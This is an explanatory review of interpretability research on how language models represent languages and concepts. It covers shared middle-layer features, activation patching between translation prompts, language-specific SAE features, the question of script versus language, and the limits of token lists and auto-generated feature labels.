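As with feature directions, the lens is least reliable in early layers, because it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts its analysis to the last ten layers because earlier readings can be unreliable. A variant called the tuned lens learns to correct for each layer's coordinates, but it is trained to reproduce the final prediction. Wendler and colleagues rejected it because it could convert an English intermediate state into the Chinese answer and so hide the effect they were looking for.

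In Gemma-3-27B, the overlap between English and Russian features peaks in the lower-middle layers. In Llama 2, the logit lens shows no relevant word in any language until about halfway through the layers. These are different models, but if both patterns hold within one model, translations have most in common at a depth where the logit lens can't yet decode the state into English or any other language.

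## Whether shared features drive the output in every language

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase can activate the same features in a model's middle layers even if those features affect the next word in only one of the languages. A feature matters to the output only if later layers respond to it. For small changes, raising its activation by $\Delta f$ changes the score of token $t$ by about

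$$\Delta\ell_t\approx\Delta f\,(g_t\cdot d)$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector and $g_t$ is the gradient of the token's score with respect to the state at that layer. The gradient depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "dog" feature has an activation of 1 in both English and French, but that $g_t\cdot d$ is 2 for "dog" in the English text and 0 for *chien* in the French one. The overlap score counts the feature as fully shared, yet the French output doesn't depend on it at all.

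Researchers can test for this dependence by changing features and observing the output. If setting a feature to zero changes the answer, the model was using that feature, but an unchanged answer could mean that another feature carries the same information. Swapping one feature for another is a stricter test, because the answer has to change to a particular new one. Damage to the model might well stop it from writing the French for "large", but would rarely make it write the French for "cold". If replacement features taken from an English prompt change the French answer correctly, the layers that produce French must respond to them too. Single grammatical features have passed a similar test during translation, and the experiments below apply it to meaning.

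### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small", in English, French (*petit*) and Chinese (小). They used the features of a cross-layer transcoder to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. The influence of a feature $a$ on a later feature $b$ is

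$$w_{a\to b}=f_a\,d_a^{\top}J\,e_b$$

Here $f_a$ is the activation of $a$, $d_a$ is its decoder vector, $e_b$ is the encoder vector of $b$, and $J$ is a matrix that describes how the model carries a change from $a$ to $b$. A feature that writes to several layers has one term for each layer. Pruning then leaves only the features and connections that contribute most to the answer.

The graphs for the three languages have the same main steps:

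1. At the word for "small", early features represent its size aspect.
2. At the last token, features in the middle layers become active when an antonym should come next.
3. The antonym features help turn "small" into "large", which activates multilingual features that promote words for "large".
4. In parallel, features for an opening quotation mark or the start of a document in a particular language track which language the prompt is in. They activate output features such as one for "big" in Chinese.

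In Anthropic's summary for general readers, the concept of largeness "gets translated out into the language of the question".

In this account, the operation (antonym), the operand ("small") and the language are separate. The researchers tested this by swapping each one while leaving the other two unchanged.

| Part changed | Features removed | Features put in | Where | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
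| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small size | Heat, from an English prompt with "hot" | Early layers, at the word for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Language of the prompt | Another language | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

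In the first two swaps, features from an English prompt produced correct answers in French and Chinese, so the later layers must be able to use the same features in all three languages. After the operation swap, the activation of the "large" features fell, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same, as expected from the proposed order of steps.

To swap the operation, however, the researchers had to set the synonym features to about six times their activation in an ordinary synonym prompt. The new answer began to overtake the original at about four times that activation. This crossover point was similar in the three languages, which supports a common mechanism, but the need for such high activation suggests that the chosen features are only partly responsible for the operation at their normal strength.

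The synonym and antonym features also don't have opposite vectors, even though their effects are opposite. All the dot products between the encoder vectors of the two groups are positive, and the lowest dot product between their decoder vectors is only slightly negative. Both groups presumably respond to a request for a related word, so their encoders have much in common.

The circuit also shows that a feature can be active in a language without having much influence on the answer. Of the 27 features in its multilingual groups, 20 are active on all three prompts, so an overlap score would count all 20 as shared. But only 10 of them appear in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence on the answer in that language.

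The graphs are missing one important connection. The antonym features seem to work partly by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, but the method holds these attention patterns fixed when it computes $J$, so it can't detect effects that depend on changing them. The researchers give this as an example of a weakness in their approach. The swaps still show that the antonym features matter, because they are run on the whole model and don't depend on the graph being complete.

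*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the antonym case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using single neurons instead of transcoder features. It reports finding no single antonym neuron common to all languages, and separate neurons for language, concept and attribute at different depths. This is compatible with the result from Claude, where the antonym step was also a group of features. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a trained dictionary can't be the source of the pattern here.

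### English as the default output

The middle of the circuit is shared between languages, but it connects more directly to English outputs. In Haiku, the multilingual "large" features often raise the scores of "large" and "big" directly, while words in other languages depend more on further features that each promote one word in one language.

The features for an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English output features. They mainly suppress other features that would otherwise suppress "large" in English and promote its equivalents in languages such as French. The model therefore answers in English when nothing pushes it towards another language.

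This fits the earlier calculation in which a neutral state scores "dog" above *chien*. It could also explain why models that receive a blend of two languages' states tend to answer in English. But saying that a model outputs English by default is a weaker claim than saying it thinks in English. Swapping early language features should affect only the translation whether the model first works out the answer in English or its middle layers are neutral. Training a model without any English comes closer to distinguishing these explanations.

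### Changing the mixture of training languages

Harrasse and colleagues trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the data. Four models have 12 layers and were trained on web text, and four have 4 layers and were trained on simple stories. For each model, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder on activations sampled evenly across languages, so that its dictionary of features wouldn't be skewed towards the dominant language.

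They scored each feature by how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the sequences activating the feature that are in language $l$, after equal sampling, the score is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l$$

A feature active only in French scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores $\log 5$, about 1.61. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the end, whatever the share of English. A transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, but the 4-layer models didn't, which suggests that the pattern requires a minimum depth.

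High entropy alone doesn't mean a feature represents the same thing in each language. A feature for commas could score 1.61, and so could one that responds to animals in French and tools in Arabic. The attribution graphs, which are more informative, contain dense clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers for calendar terms, opposites and other content words, while the circuits that predict determiners are largely language-specific.

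The first version of the paper, from November 2025, claimed "strong evidence for pivot language representations". The team used "pivot language" to mean the shared internal representation, but the phrase suggests that the model translates everything into one real language. The abstract of the third version, from February 2026, describes a shared space instead, although "pivot language" still appears in the body. The new wording fits the results better, because even some graphs from the model trained on 90% English lack the late cluster of English features, and the model trained without English also has shared middle layers.

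Near the end of the network, a small number of features help determine the output language. Each is active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language. They are mostly inactive at the start of a sequence, where the language is still unclear, especially among French, English and German. A linear model can predict their activity from features in the first layers and from the token embeddings, so the model seems to carry information about language past the shared middle layers.

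Harrasse and colleagues set one language's late features to zero and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking. Moving it to first place usually required changing more features or trying several strengths. So these features affect the output language but don't control it alone. Dominant languages have fewer of these features than other languages, as one would expect if English is the default.

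*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a different method and also finds that the choice of output language occupies a small part of the model's state. The model infers from examples in the prompt which language to translate into, and this information lies largely in a 92-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state. Swapping only that part between prompts for two languages succeeded in 66.7% of cases in one direction and 65.3% in the other, while swapping everything outside it never succeeded. However, copying only the 92 dimensions from an intact prompt into a corrupted one gave an accuracy of just 29.6%, so the rest of the state is still needed to translate the word.

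### Moving a concept between translations

The swaps in Haiku depend on a dictionary of features, but activation patching doesn't. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it on word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They gave the model two prompts, one to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian and another to translate a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

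| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer in the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

In the first group of layers, copying the last token's state did not change the answer. From layer 12, the copied state carried over the output language, and from about layer 17 it also carried over the concept. The last token's state therefore acquires the output language before the concept, so the model can represent them separately at that position. A related study found the reverse order for factual questions.

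This result doesn't settle whether the concept itself is shared. The model could contain one neutral concept that it expresses in any language, or it could contain a separate concept for each language and a separate translation step for each pair. Dumas and colleagues argued that an average over languages would distinguish these. If the state for concept $C$ in language $i$ is a sum of a concept part and a language part, then

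$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_C+u_i)=v_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i$$

The average keeps the whole concept part and blends only the language parts. If concept and language were entangled, no translation step should be able to use the average.

Researchers averaged a model's internal states for the same concept across five prompts, each with a different input and output language. They then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt at the last token of the French word, in one layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave a high probability to the averaged concept in Chinese, higher than when they inserted a state from a single prompt. Averaging also improved translation in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also write definitions from averaged states, and these were at least as good as those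 it wrote when given the word.

Chinese was among the five input languages, so a separate Chinese concept could have supplied a fifth of the average. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. They repeated the experiment with 256 pairs of unrelated nouns on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European and other languages. They also checked the whole word the model wrote, because a correct first token can turn into the wrong word, as when "organ" continues as "organizer".

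For most language pairs, averaged states still produced the intended word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even at early checkpoints. The team also took states from prompts that copy an English word, which should be the best source if concepts are stored in English form. For English output, they were the best source at first, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than averages that contained no English, and sometimes did worse. But in Schut and colleagues' steering experiments, vectors from English sentences worked best in every language. The two results come from different models and methods, and English makes up half or less of EuroLLM's training data.

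Körner and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that averaging helps partly by resolving ambiguous words and preventing copying, rather than by giving a cleaner concept and better translation. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado" when the expected answer was "attorney", and averaging corrected this because the words for "attorney" in the other languages don't also mean a fruit. Averaging also stopped the model from copying the French *tour* unchanged into English, where the expected answer was "tower". Dumas and colleagues found no improvement from averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages, which makes sense if much of the benefit comes from removing ambiguities specific to one language.

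When the averaged state failed, the output was more often partly right than completely wrong. It might be a broader word ("drink" for "liquor"), a related one ("dress" for "skirt") or the right word in the wrong form. Wrong forms made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, which has far more inflection than English or Chinese. The shared state can specify the lexeme while later layers determine its form.

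All these experiments used common nouns. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test words that have no equivalent in many languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### Why accuracy still differs between languages

A model that can answer a question in English may get it wrong in Italian, though it might be expected to answer correctly in both if languages share the middle of the computation. Sun, Huang and colleagues studied multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts, in *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed "the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris is" with "Washington" in English, but answered "Toronto" in Italian.

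The researchers traced the neurons and attention heads behind such answers. Many of the important neurons were the same across languages, including some for "United States of America" and "Washington D.C.". English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic also shared seven of the ten most important attention heads. But a head that read from the "America" neurons in English read from "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the Italian answer became "Washington".

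The researchers conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to access it in some languages. The intervention supports only part of this conclusion. Because it supplies the country, it shows that the Italian circuit can get from the United States to Washington, but not whether the circuit could have found Anna Faris's citizenship. A wrong country also doesn't fully explain "Toronto", since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

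Ablation gives stronger evidence that the components matter. Removing the 50 most important neurons or the 40 most important heads brought accuracy on the selected questions close to zero, and removing random ones had almost no effect. The team then trained only the most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. The table shows test-set accuracy in per cent.

| Language | Before | Top 40 heads trained | Bottom 100 heads trained |
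|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.0 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| Japanese | 10.0 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Chinese | 19.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Arabic | 11.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Polish | 11.9 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Hebrew | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Vietnamese | 18.2 | 21.4 | 20.3 |
| Italian | 20.0 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| Average | 15.3 | 18.6 | 17.6 |

Training on Japanese helped every other language, as expected if the languages share a circuit. But training the bottom 100 heads, presumably those ranked least important, gave about two thirds of the average improvement. English also gained more than any language except Japanese, even though the heads were supposed to work in English already. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at this kind of question, and only some from correcting misdirected attention.

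A model can also do worse in one language for reasons other than misdirected attention. It has to convert the input into a form the shared circuit can use, then turn the circuit's result into a word. As an invented example, suppose the shared step succeeds 90% of the time in both English and Arabic, while reading the question and writing the answer each succeed 98% of the time in English but 85% in Arabic. The model then answers correctly 86% of the time in English and 65% in Arabic. There is evidence of real losses in both reading and writing.

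Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had trained it on equal amounts of each language. The model's first layers, up to layer 3 of 12, then had to reassemble the words before processing their meaning. This helps explain why even their model with equal training data did better in English.

Patching in EuroLLM more clearly separates reading a word from expressing its concept in the output language, because it inserts the concept after the model has read the word. The input language then mattered much less, and the remaining difficulty was in expressing the concept. Accuracy for Chinese and Russian output never rose above what the model achieved when translating into those languages from English. The gains were largest for English output, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of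 the training data.

Harrasse and colleagues also looked for weak points by fine-tuning a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and comparing its features before and after. The features changed most in the last layers, where the altered features raised the probability of words in the language being trained. They infer that these layers most needed repair. But training on a single language would raise the probability of that language's words in any model, even one whose late layers already worked well, so the location of the changes is weak evidence of where the original fault was.

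## Features tied to one language or script

When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single language, the features that changed the most were ones that promote words of that language. Many features are active in only one language because what they represent, such as a rare French word, hardly ever appears outside that language. Researchers who study language-specific features usually look for broader ones, such as a feature that is active throughout French text regardless of topic. Such a feature could represent the language separately from the concept.

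### Measuring a preference for one language

One way to find these features is to run translations of the same sentences through a model and compare each feature's averages. Deng and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 sentences in each of ten languages (English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic). Let $m_k$ be a feature's average activation on text in language $k$, and $K$ the number of languages. The feature's monolinguality score for language $L$ is

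$$\nu_L=m_L-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq L}m_k$$

which is its average in that language minus its average in the others. For most languages, the top feature in a layer scored far higher than the next few. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a high average activation in Chinese and a very low one in the other nine languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that other researchers had devised for single neurons. It ignores how strongly a feature is active and counts only how often. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the feature is active, then

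$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$$

This is the entropy score that Harrasse and colleagues used, except that it counts tokens instead of sequences. The table shows both scores for four invented features and five languages. Each feature has an activation of 10 whenever it is active.

| Invented feature | Active on French tokens | Active on Spanish tokens | Active in each of three other languages | $\nu$ for French | LAPE |
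|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 40% | 1% | 1% | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| French and Spanish text | 40% | 36% | 1% | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Commas | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.61 |
| One French word | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0 |

The feature for French text has low entropy, and the comma feature has the maximum. But the feature for the single French word has the lowest entropy, although it is active on only one French token in a thousand. Monolinguality can be high even when a feature responds to two languages. The feature for French and Spanish still scores 3.0 for French, because its high value for Spanish is averaged over four languages. This also happens in real models. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that Deng and colleagues ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

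Andrylie and colleagues added filters that deal with both problems. They kept a feature only if, in at least one language, it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples. They then counted a remaining feature as specific to a language only if it was active less than half as often in every other language. These filters would remove the feature for one French word and the feature for French and Spanish.

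### How many there are, and where

In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed these filters for 15 languages. That is 36 per language on average, or about two in each of the model's 16 layers.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, reached a similar number without comparing languages. They collected the features of Llama 3.1 8B that were active in every one of 100 sentences in a language. Many of these respond to punctuation, spaces and other things that occur in any text. To remove them, the team built sequences of similar length from random tokens and discarded every feature that was also active in all of those. This removed nearly all the candidates, typically leaving fewer than five features per language in the layer they examined, about nine tenths of the way through the model.

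English had the fewest language-specific features, and its top feature was barely active even on English text. Wong and colleagues attribute this to multilingual models' bias toward English. General concepts may be entangled with English representations, which would make it hard for an SAE to isolate a feature for English alone.

The filter may also contribute. Many tokens in Llama's vocabulary are English words or pieces of them, so a random sequence will usually contain some, and the filter could discard a feature for English along with the features for punctuation. The filter can't be the whole explanation, though, because Harrasse and colleagues used a different method and also found fewer language-specific features for dominant languages.

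The method uses only one language at a time, so it also can't exclude features shared by closely related languages. For example, it would count a feature for both Spanish and Portuguese as a Portuguese feature. The team checked that each language's top feature stayed near zero on the other test languages, but for Portuguese these were English, German, Polish and Chinese, none of which is closely related to it.

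The two studies differ somewhat on where language-specific features occur in the network. Andrylie and colleagues found most of them in the middle and late layers, along with features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Wong and colleagues found the most language-specific features at the start and end of the network, with much stronger activations at the end. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the earliest features were also highly specific to one language. Many early features presumably respond to single words or word pieces, which are too rare to pass a 10% filter.

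### What the features respond to

Features tied to one language respond to the surrounding text as well as to the token itself. Deng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun, then replacing the noun with its translation into other languages. A Spanish sentence before a French or Korean noun raised the activation of the Spanish features on that noun, though not to the level they reach on a Spanish noun, and lowered the activation of the French or Korean features.

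Both effects were stronger in deeper layers, where the model is predicting the next word. After a Spanish sentence, that word is likely to be Spanish, even if the last noun was Korean. The effects were also stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The test used only five sentences per language, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Some auto-interpretation labels for language-specific features are narrow. In Andrylie and colleagues' study, a label for one Thai feature mentions the word "Thailand", one for a Portuguese feature mentions "Brazil", and two for Korean features mention King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. These labels can't be complete descriptions, because every selected feature is active on more than a tenth of the tokens in its language, and ordinary Thai text doesn't mention Thailand nearly that often. The labels describe the passages where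 a feature is most active and leave out its weaker, more frequent activity.

A feature can also activate strongly in the wrong language. One feature selected for Japanese is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. LAPE penalises this only slightly, because it measures how often a feature is active, not how strongly.

As a group, the features still identify languages well. Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's features were active over a text and chose the language with the highest count. With Llama 3.2 1B, this method was slightly less accurate than fastText's language classifier and much more accurate than the same method with single neurons. With Gemma 2, both features and neurons came close to fastText overall but did worse on certain languages. The count favours languages with more features, which can cause errors on text that mixes languages.

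### Removing and adding them

To test whether the model uses these features, Deng and colleagues removed the directions of each language's top two features from the residual stream, one layer at a time. If $\hat d$ is a feature's decoder vector, scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$x'=x-(\hat d\cdot x)\,\hat d$$

This removes more than setting the feature to zero would, because other features may also contribute along the same direction. Even so, prediction loss rose far more on text in the target language than on other text. In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss on French text by more than the two separate removals combined, which suggests that each feature can partly replace the other. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effect of removing both was the sum of the separate effects.

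Wong and colleagues repeated this test with their own features in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found losses mainly in the target language, and these were generally larger in later layers. Removing the English features had almost no effect.

Amplifying the features can change the language a model writes. Andrylie and colleagues did this at every token and in many layers at once, starting from an empty prompt. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B began an English programming exercise about hygiene during illness and switched to French partway through. In another, with German features amplified, it wrote a line of code that used English commands to print a German message. Stronger amplification produced the target language more often, but also more incoherent text.

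Deng and colleagues instead used the features to decide where to apply a steering vector, which pushes the model from one language to another. They added the vector only at tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, doing this in three consecutive layers made the model continue in the new language more often than an ordinary steering vector in one layer did. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of selecting tokens from that of using three layers, although ordinary steering vectors did worse when the team applied them in several layers.

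People who build search systems have a practical reason to remove language features. Many of these systems turn each text into a single vector and look for similar vectors, and texts in the same language can have similar vectors even when they are about different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LANGSAE EDITING*, using Chinese queries and a pool of documents in ten languages. After they set aside the correct answers from the top 20 results for each query, an average of about 17 of the remaining results were in Chinese.

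The team then trained an SAE on the text vectors, set the features active on at least 99.9% of texts in a language to zero, and rebuilt the vectors. The number of irrelevant Chinese results fell from 17 to about 5. The table shows nDCG@20, a score that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first 20 results.

| Benchmark and queries | Original vectors | Rebuilt, nothing removed | Rebuilt, language features removed |
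|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, all languages | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Belebele, Chinese | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Belebele, Russian | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| XQuAD, all languages | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Rebuilding the vectors made little difference by itself, so nearly all the gain came from removing features. The vectors must also have kept most of their meaning, because relevant documents in other languages rose in the ranking. But the team also removed features that were frequent in several languages, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from removing features specific to one language.

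### Language or script?

A feature that is active throughout Hindi text could respond to Hindi or to Devanagari, the script in which people usually write it. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* separates the two by converting text in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, into Latin letters. The researchers used LAPE to select language-associated units (SAE features or single neurons) separately for the original and the romanised text, then compared the two sets.

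The units for a language in its own script and in romanised form typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. The units for romanised text also barely overlapped with those for English, so the models weren't just treating it as English. Even removing the accents and other marks from romanised Hindi changed its set of units considerably. Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher overlap, as expected if the method works.

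In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron overlap reached about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16, while SAE feature overlap stayed low throughout. The sets also stayed largely separate in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These larger models could translate romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain the low overlap.

The selection rules may exaggerate the separation. An SAE feature that is active in 99% of Hindi samples in Devanagari and 97% of romanised ones passes the 98% threshold for Devanagari and fails it for romanised text. But the researchers used the same thresholds when they shuffled the words in each sentence, and shuffling changed the selected features much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the overlap between the features selected for normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. It was somewhat lower for SAE features in several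 languages that use Latin letters.

The shuffling result shows that most of these units don't depend on word order. It can't show whether they respond to language or script, because a shuffled Hindi sentence still consists of Hindi words in Devanagari.

The researchers also tested neurons selected only for text in its usual script. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the English neurons' values with their averages on Hindi text raised perplexity by 50%. Replacing the Hindi neurons' values with their averages on English text lowered perplexity to about a third of its original value, which the paper attributes to the model switching to English. In Llama 3 8B, intervening on such Hindi neurons raised perplexity almost eightfold. Perplexity is hard to interpret here because it fell in one model and rose in the other, but both changes were far larger than the effect of changing random neurons, so the models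 do use these script-dependent neurons.

### Why the two Serbian scripts overlap

Serbian seems to give the opposite result, since a sentence activates mostly the same features in Cyrillic and Latin letters. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) also reports this for five Gemma 3 models, in a smaller study with 30 groups of sentences. Features overlapped by an average of 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

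Both results could hold in a single model. Suppose that a text activates 22 features, five of which depend on the script. Changing the script replaces those five and leaves the other 17 unchanged. The overlap across all active features is then

$$\frac{17}{22+22-17}=0.63$$

while the overlap among the script-dependent features is zero. The result of this invented example is close to the 0.65 that Karne's smaller study gives for Gemma-3-27B. The romanisation study looked only at units selected for their language preference, and so left out most of the features that would represent what a sentence is about.

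Romanised text is also rare, whereas Serbians use both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. The models have therefore had far less opportunity to learn that romanised Hindi corresponds to Hindi in Devanagari than to learn that the two forms of written Serbian correspond.

Karne's smaller study also offers weak evidence of features that respond to Serbian in either alphabet. Unrelated sentences shared more features when they were in the two Serbian scripts (0.28) than when one was in Serbian and the other in English (0.19). However, features for Slavic grammar in general could produce the same difference.

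The romanisation experiments therefore support only the conclusion that features selected for their preference for a language depend heavily on script, at least when one version of the text is rare. The paper's broader claim, that models process different scripts in disjoint spaces, doesn't follow, because the researchers didn't measure the overlap of all active features. Karne's results show that a change of script can leave most features unchanged, but only for Serbian. Romanised Hindi might still activate different content features from Hindi in Devanagari. Counting all the active features for both versions would test this directly.

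### When the output language is fixed

A model's state can contain information about the output language long before the model writes anything. *Language Defaults Before Content* examines when this information appears relative to the content. The researchers chose sentences that a model translates well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, but badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a successful prompt with a different sentence, which supplies the same target language but the wrong content.

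In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 16 made most outputs English. A state from the wrong sentence worked just as well as one from the right sentence, so the state at that depth supplied the language but not yet the content. One layer later, the state from the right sentence began to give better translations than the state from the wrong one.

A reading test with four possible answers per question showed the same change. Copying the state from the same question in a language the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions gave accuracy near 25%, which is chance level.

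When the new target language was not English, the output mostly didn't switch until layers 22–24. The order was the same in two other models.

| Model | Number of layers | English | Content | A specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The evidence for the last column is weaker because it comes from closely related languages. In Gemma, at most 12% of outputs switched between Swedish and Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, and at most 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. Up to 44% switched between Khmer and Chinese, which use different scripts. In Llama, the change to English was also gradual, so it is less clearly separate from the content.

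The paper describes the early signal as a default to English. But every successful prompt in that part of the experiment asked for English, so the result shows only that the state distinguishes English from the other target languages by then. Circuit evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku better supports a default.

Dumas and colleagues found that Italian could transfer before the concept in Llama 2 7B. This seems to conflict with the last column, but Italian may belong in the early group with English, where the newer study places widely used languages in Latin script.

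Sparse features captured little of the switch to English. At layer 15 of Gemma, the 50 best features accounted for 48% of the squared length of the direction that separates the two sets of prompts, compared with 80% at layer 13. The researchers also picked three to seven features per layer that clearly responded to the languages involved, and removed or added them at the last token. The share of English output stayed at 0–5%, whereas copying the whole state raised it to 76–97%. English is a hard case for this test because it has so few language-specific features. Andrylie and colleagues did change the output language with SAE features, but they intervened at every token and in many layers.

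At layers 24 and 25, the 50 best features accounted for 91–95% of the direction between closely related languages (Swedish and Nynorsk, or Ukrainian and Russian), but changing these features at the last token had no clear effect on the output language. Even copying the whole state at that token switched the language of only 6–7% of outputs. The choice between close relatives therefore probably also depends on information at other tokens, perhaps in the five example translations in each prompt.

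## What a group of related words tells you about a direction

Features can separate two languages well without controlling which one the model writes. A list of related words is usually weaker evidence than this kind of separation, because it contains only the few tokens or passages that score highest. Researchers still use such lists to conclude what a direction represents, whether the model uses it, and what changing it will do, although each conclusion needs its own evidence.

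### How much evidence a token list contains

The clearest group by meaning that Miyashita found in Gemma 2 2B comes from the fifteenth singular vector of the output matrix. Its top 15 tokens fall into a few families:

| Relation | Tokens |
|---|---|
| One word with and without a leading space | "Ironically" (twice), "obviously" (twice) |
| More than necessary | "needlessly", "unnecessarily", "unduly" |
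| Bound to happen, or happening in the end | "inevitably", "invariably", "eventually" |
| Others | "conceivably", "ideally", "Sometime", *malheureusement* ("unfortunately"), "mittedly" (the end of "admittedly") |

These 15 tokens contain 13 words and perhaps nine distinct meanings. Miyashita describes them as epistemic adverbs, meaning adverbs about what the speaker knows or believes, but "needlessly" and "unduly" don't fit that description. Nearly all of them do share the ending *-ly* or its French equivalent, *-ment*.

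Tokens that differ only in a leading space tend to have similar vectors, so seeing both versions of "obviously" in the list adds little. A rough count of the separate pieces of evidence comes from Miyashita's Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS), the average cosine similarity between the top $k$ tokens' vectors. Scale each of those vectors to length 1 and let $\bar u$ be their average. Then

$$\frac{1}{\lVert\bar u\rVert^2}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{VCS}}$$

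This number is 1 if all the vectors are identical and $k$ if they are all at right angles. The adverb list has a VCS of 0.28 over its top 20 tokens, which gives about three. The list of words with the long s has a VCS of 0.88, which gives 1.1, so its 20 tokens are hardly better evidence than one. (The whole vocabulary may share a common component that raises every similarity, in which case both counts are a little too low.)

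The layer-3 feature for "have" is a more extreme case. Ten of its top tokens are "have", "has", "had", "HAVE" and their Greek, Dutch, Italian and Indonesian equivalents. If Gemma's unembedding vectors for these words are already close together, any direction near one of them will produce most of the list, so the ten tokens would not be ten independent confirmations of what the feature represents.

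A simple control is to list the nearest neighbours of the top token's unembedding vector. If they are almost the same as the component's top tokens, the component's list shows little more than which word its direction is near. A group that the neighbours don't reproduce is more interesting, because the component connects words whose unembedding vectors are not close together.

### Labels that stop working in Serbian

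A label is a further step away from the evidence, since a language model usually writes it from a feature's top-activating passages. These passages tend to be in the languages that dominate the corpus. Karne tested whether such labels still hold in a less common language, using the same parallel sentences in English, Russian and Serbian as in the overlap study. The procedure had four steps:

1. At four layers of Gemma-3-27B, Karne collected the features that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Such a feature is unlikely to depend on spelling or wording.
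2. Karne took the features' labels from Neuronpedia, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written them.
3. A second Claude model sorted the labels. Karne kept those that describe content, such as "airport" or "diseases and conditions", and discarded the third that mostly described spelling, formatting or a particular language.
4. For every remaining pair of a feature and a sentence, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the sentence. If it wasn't, this counted as a miss.

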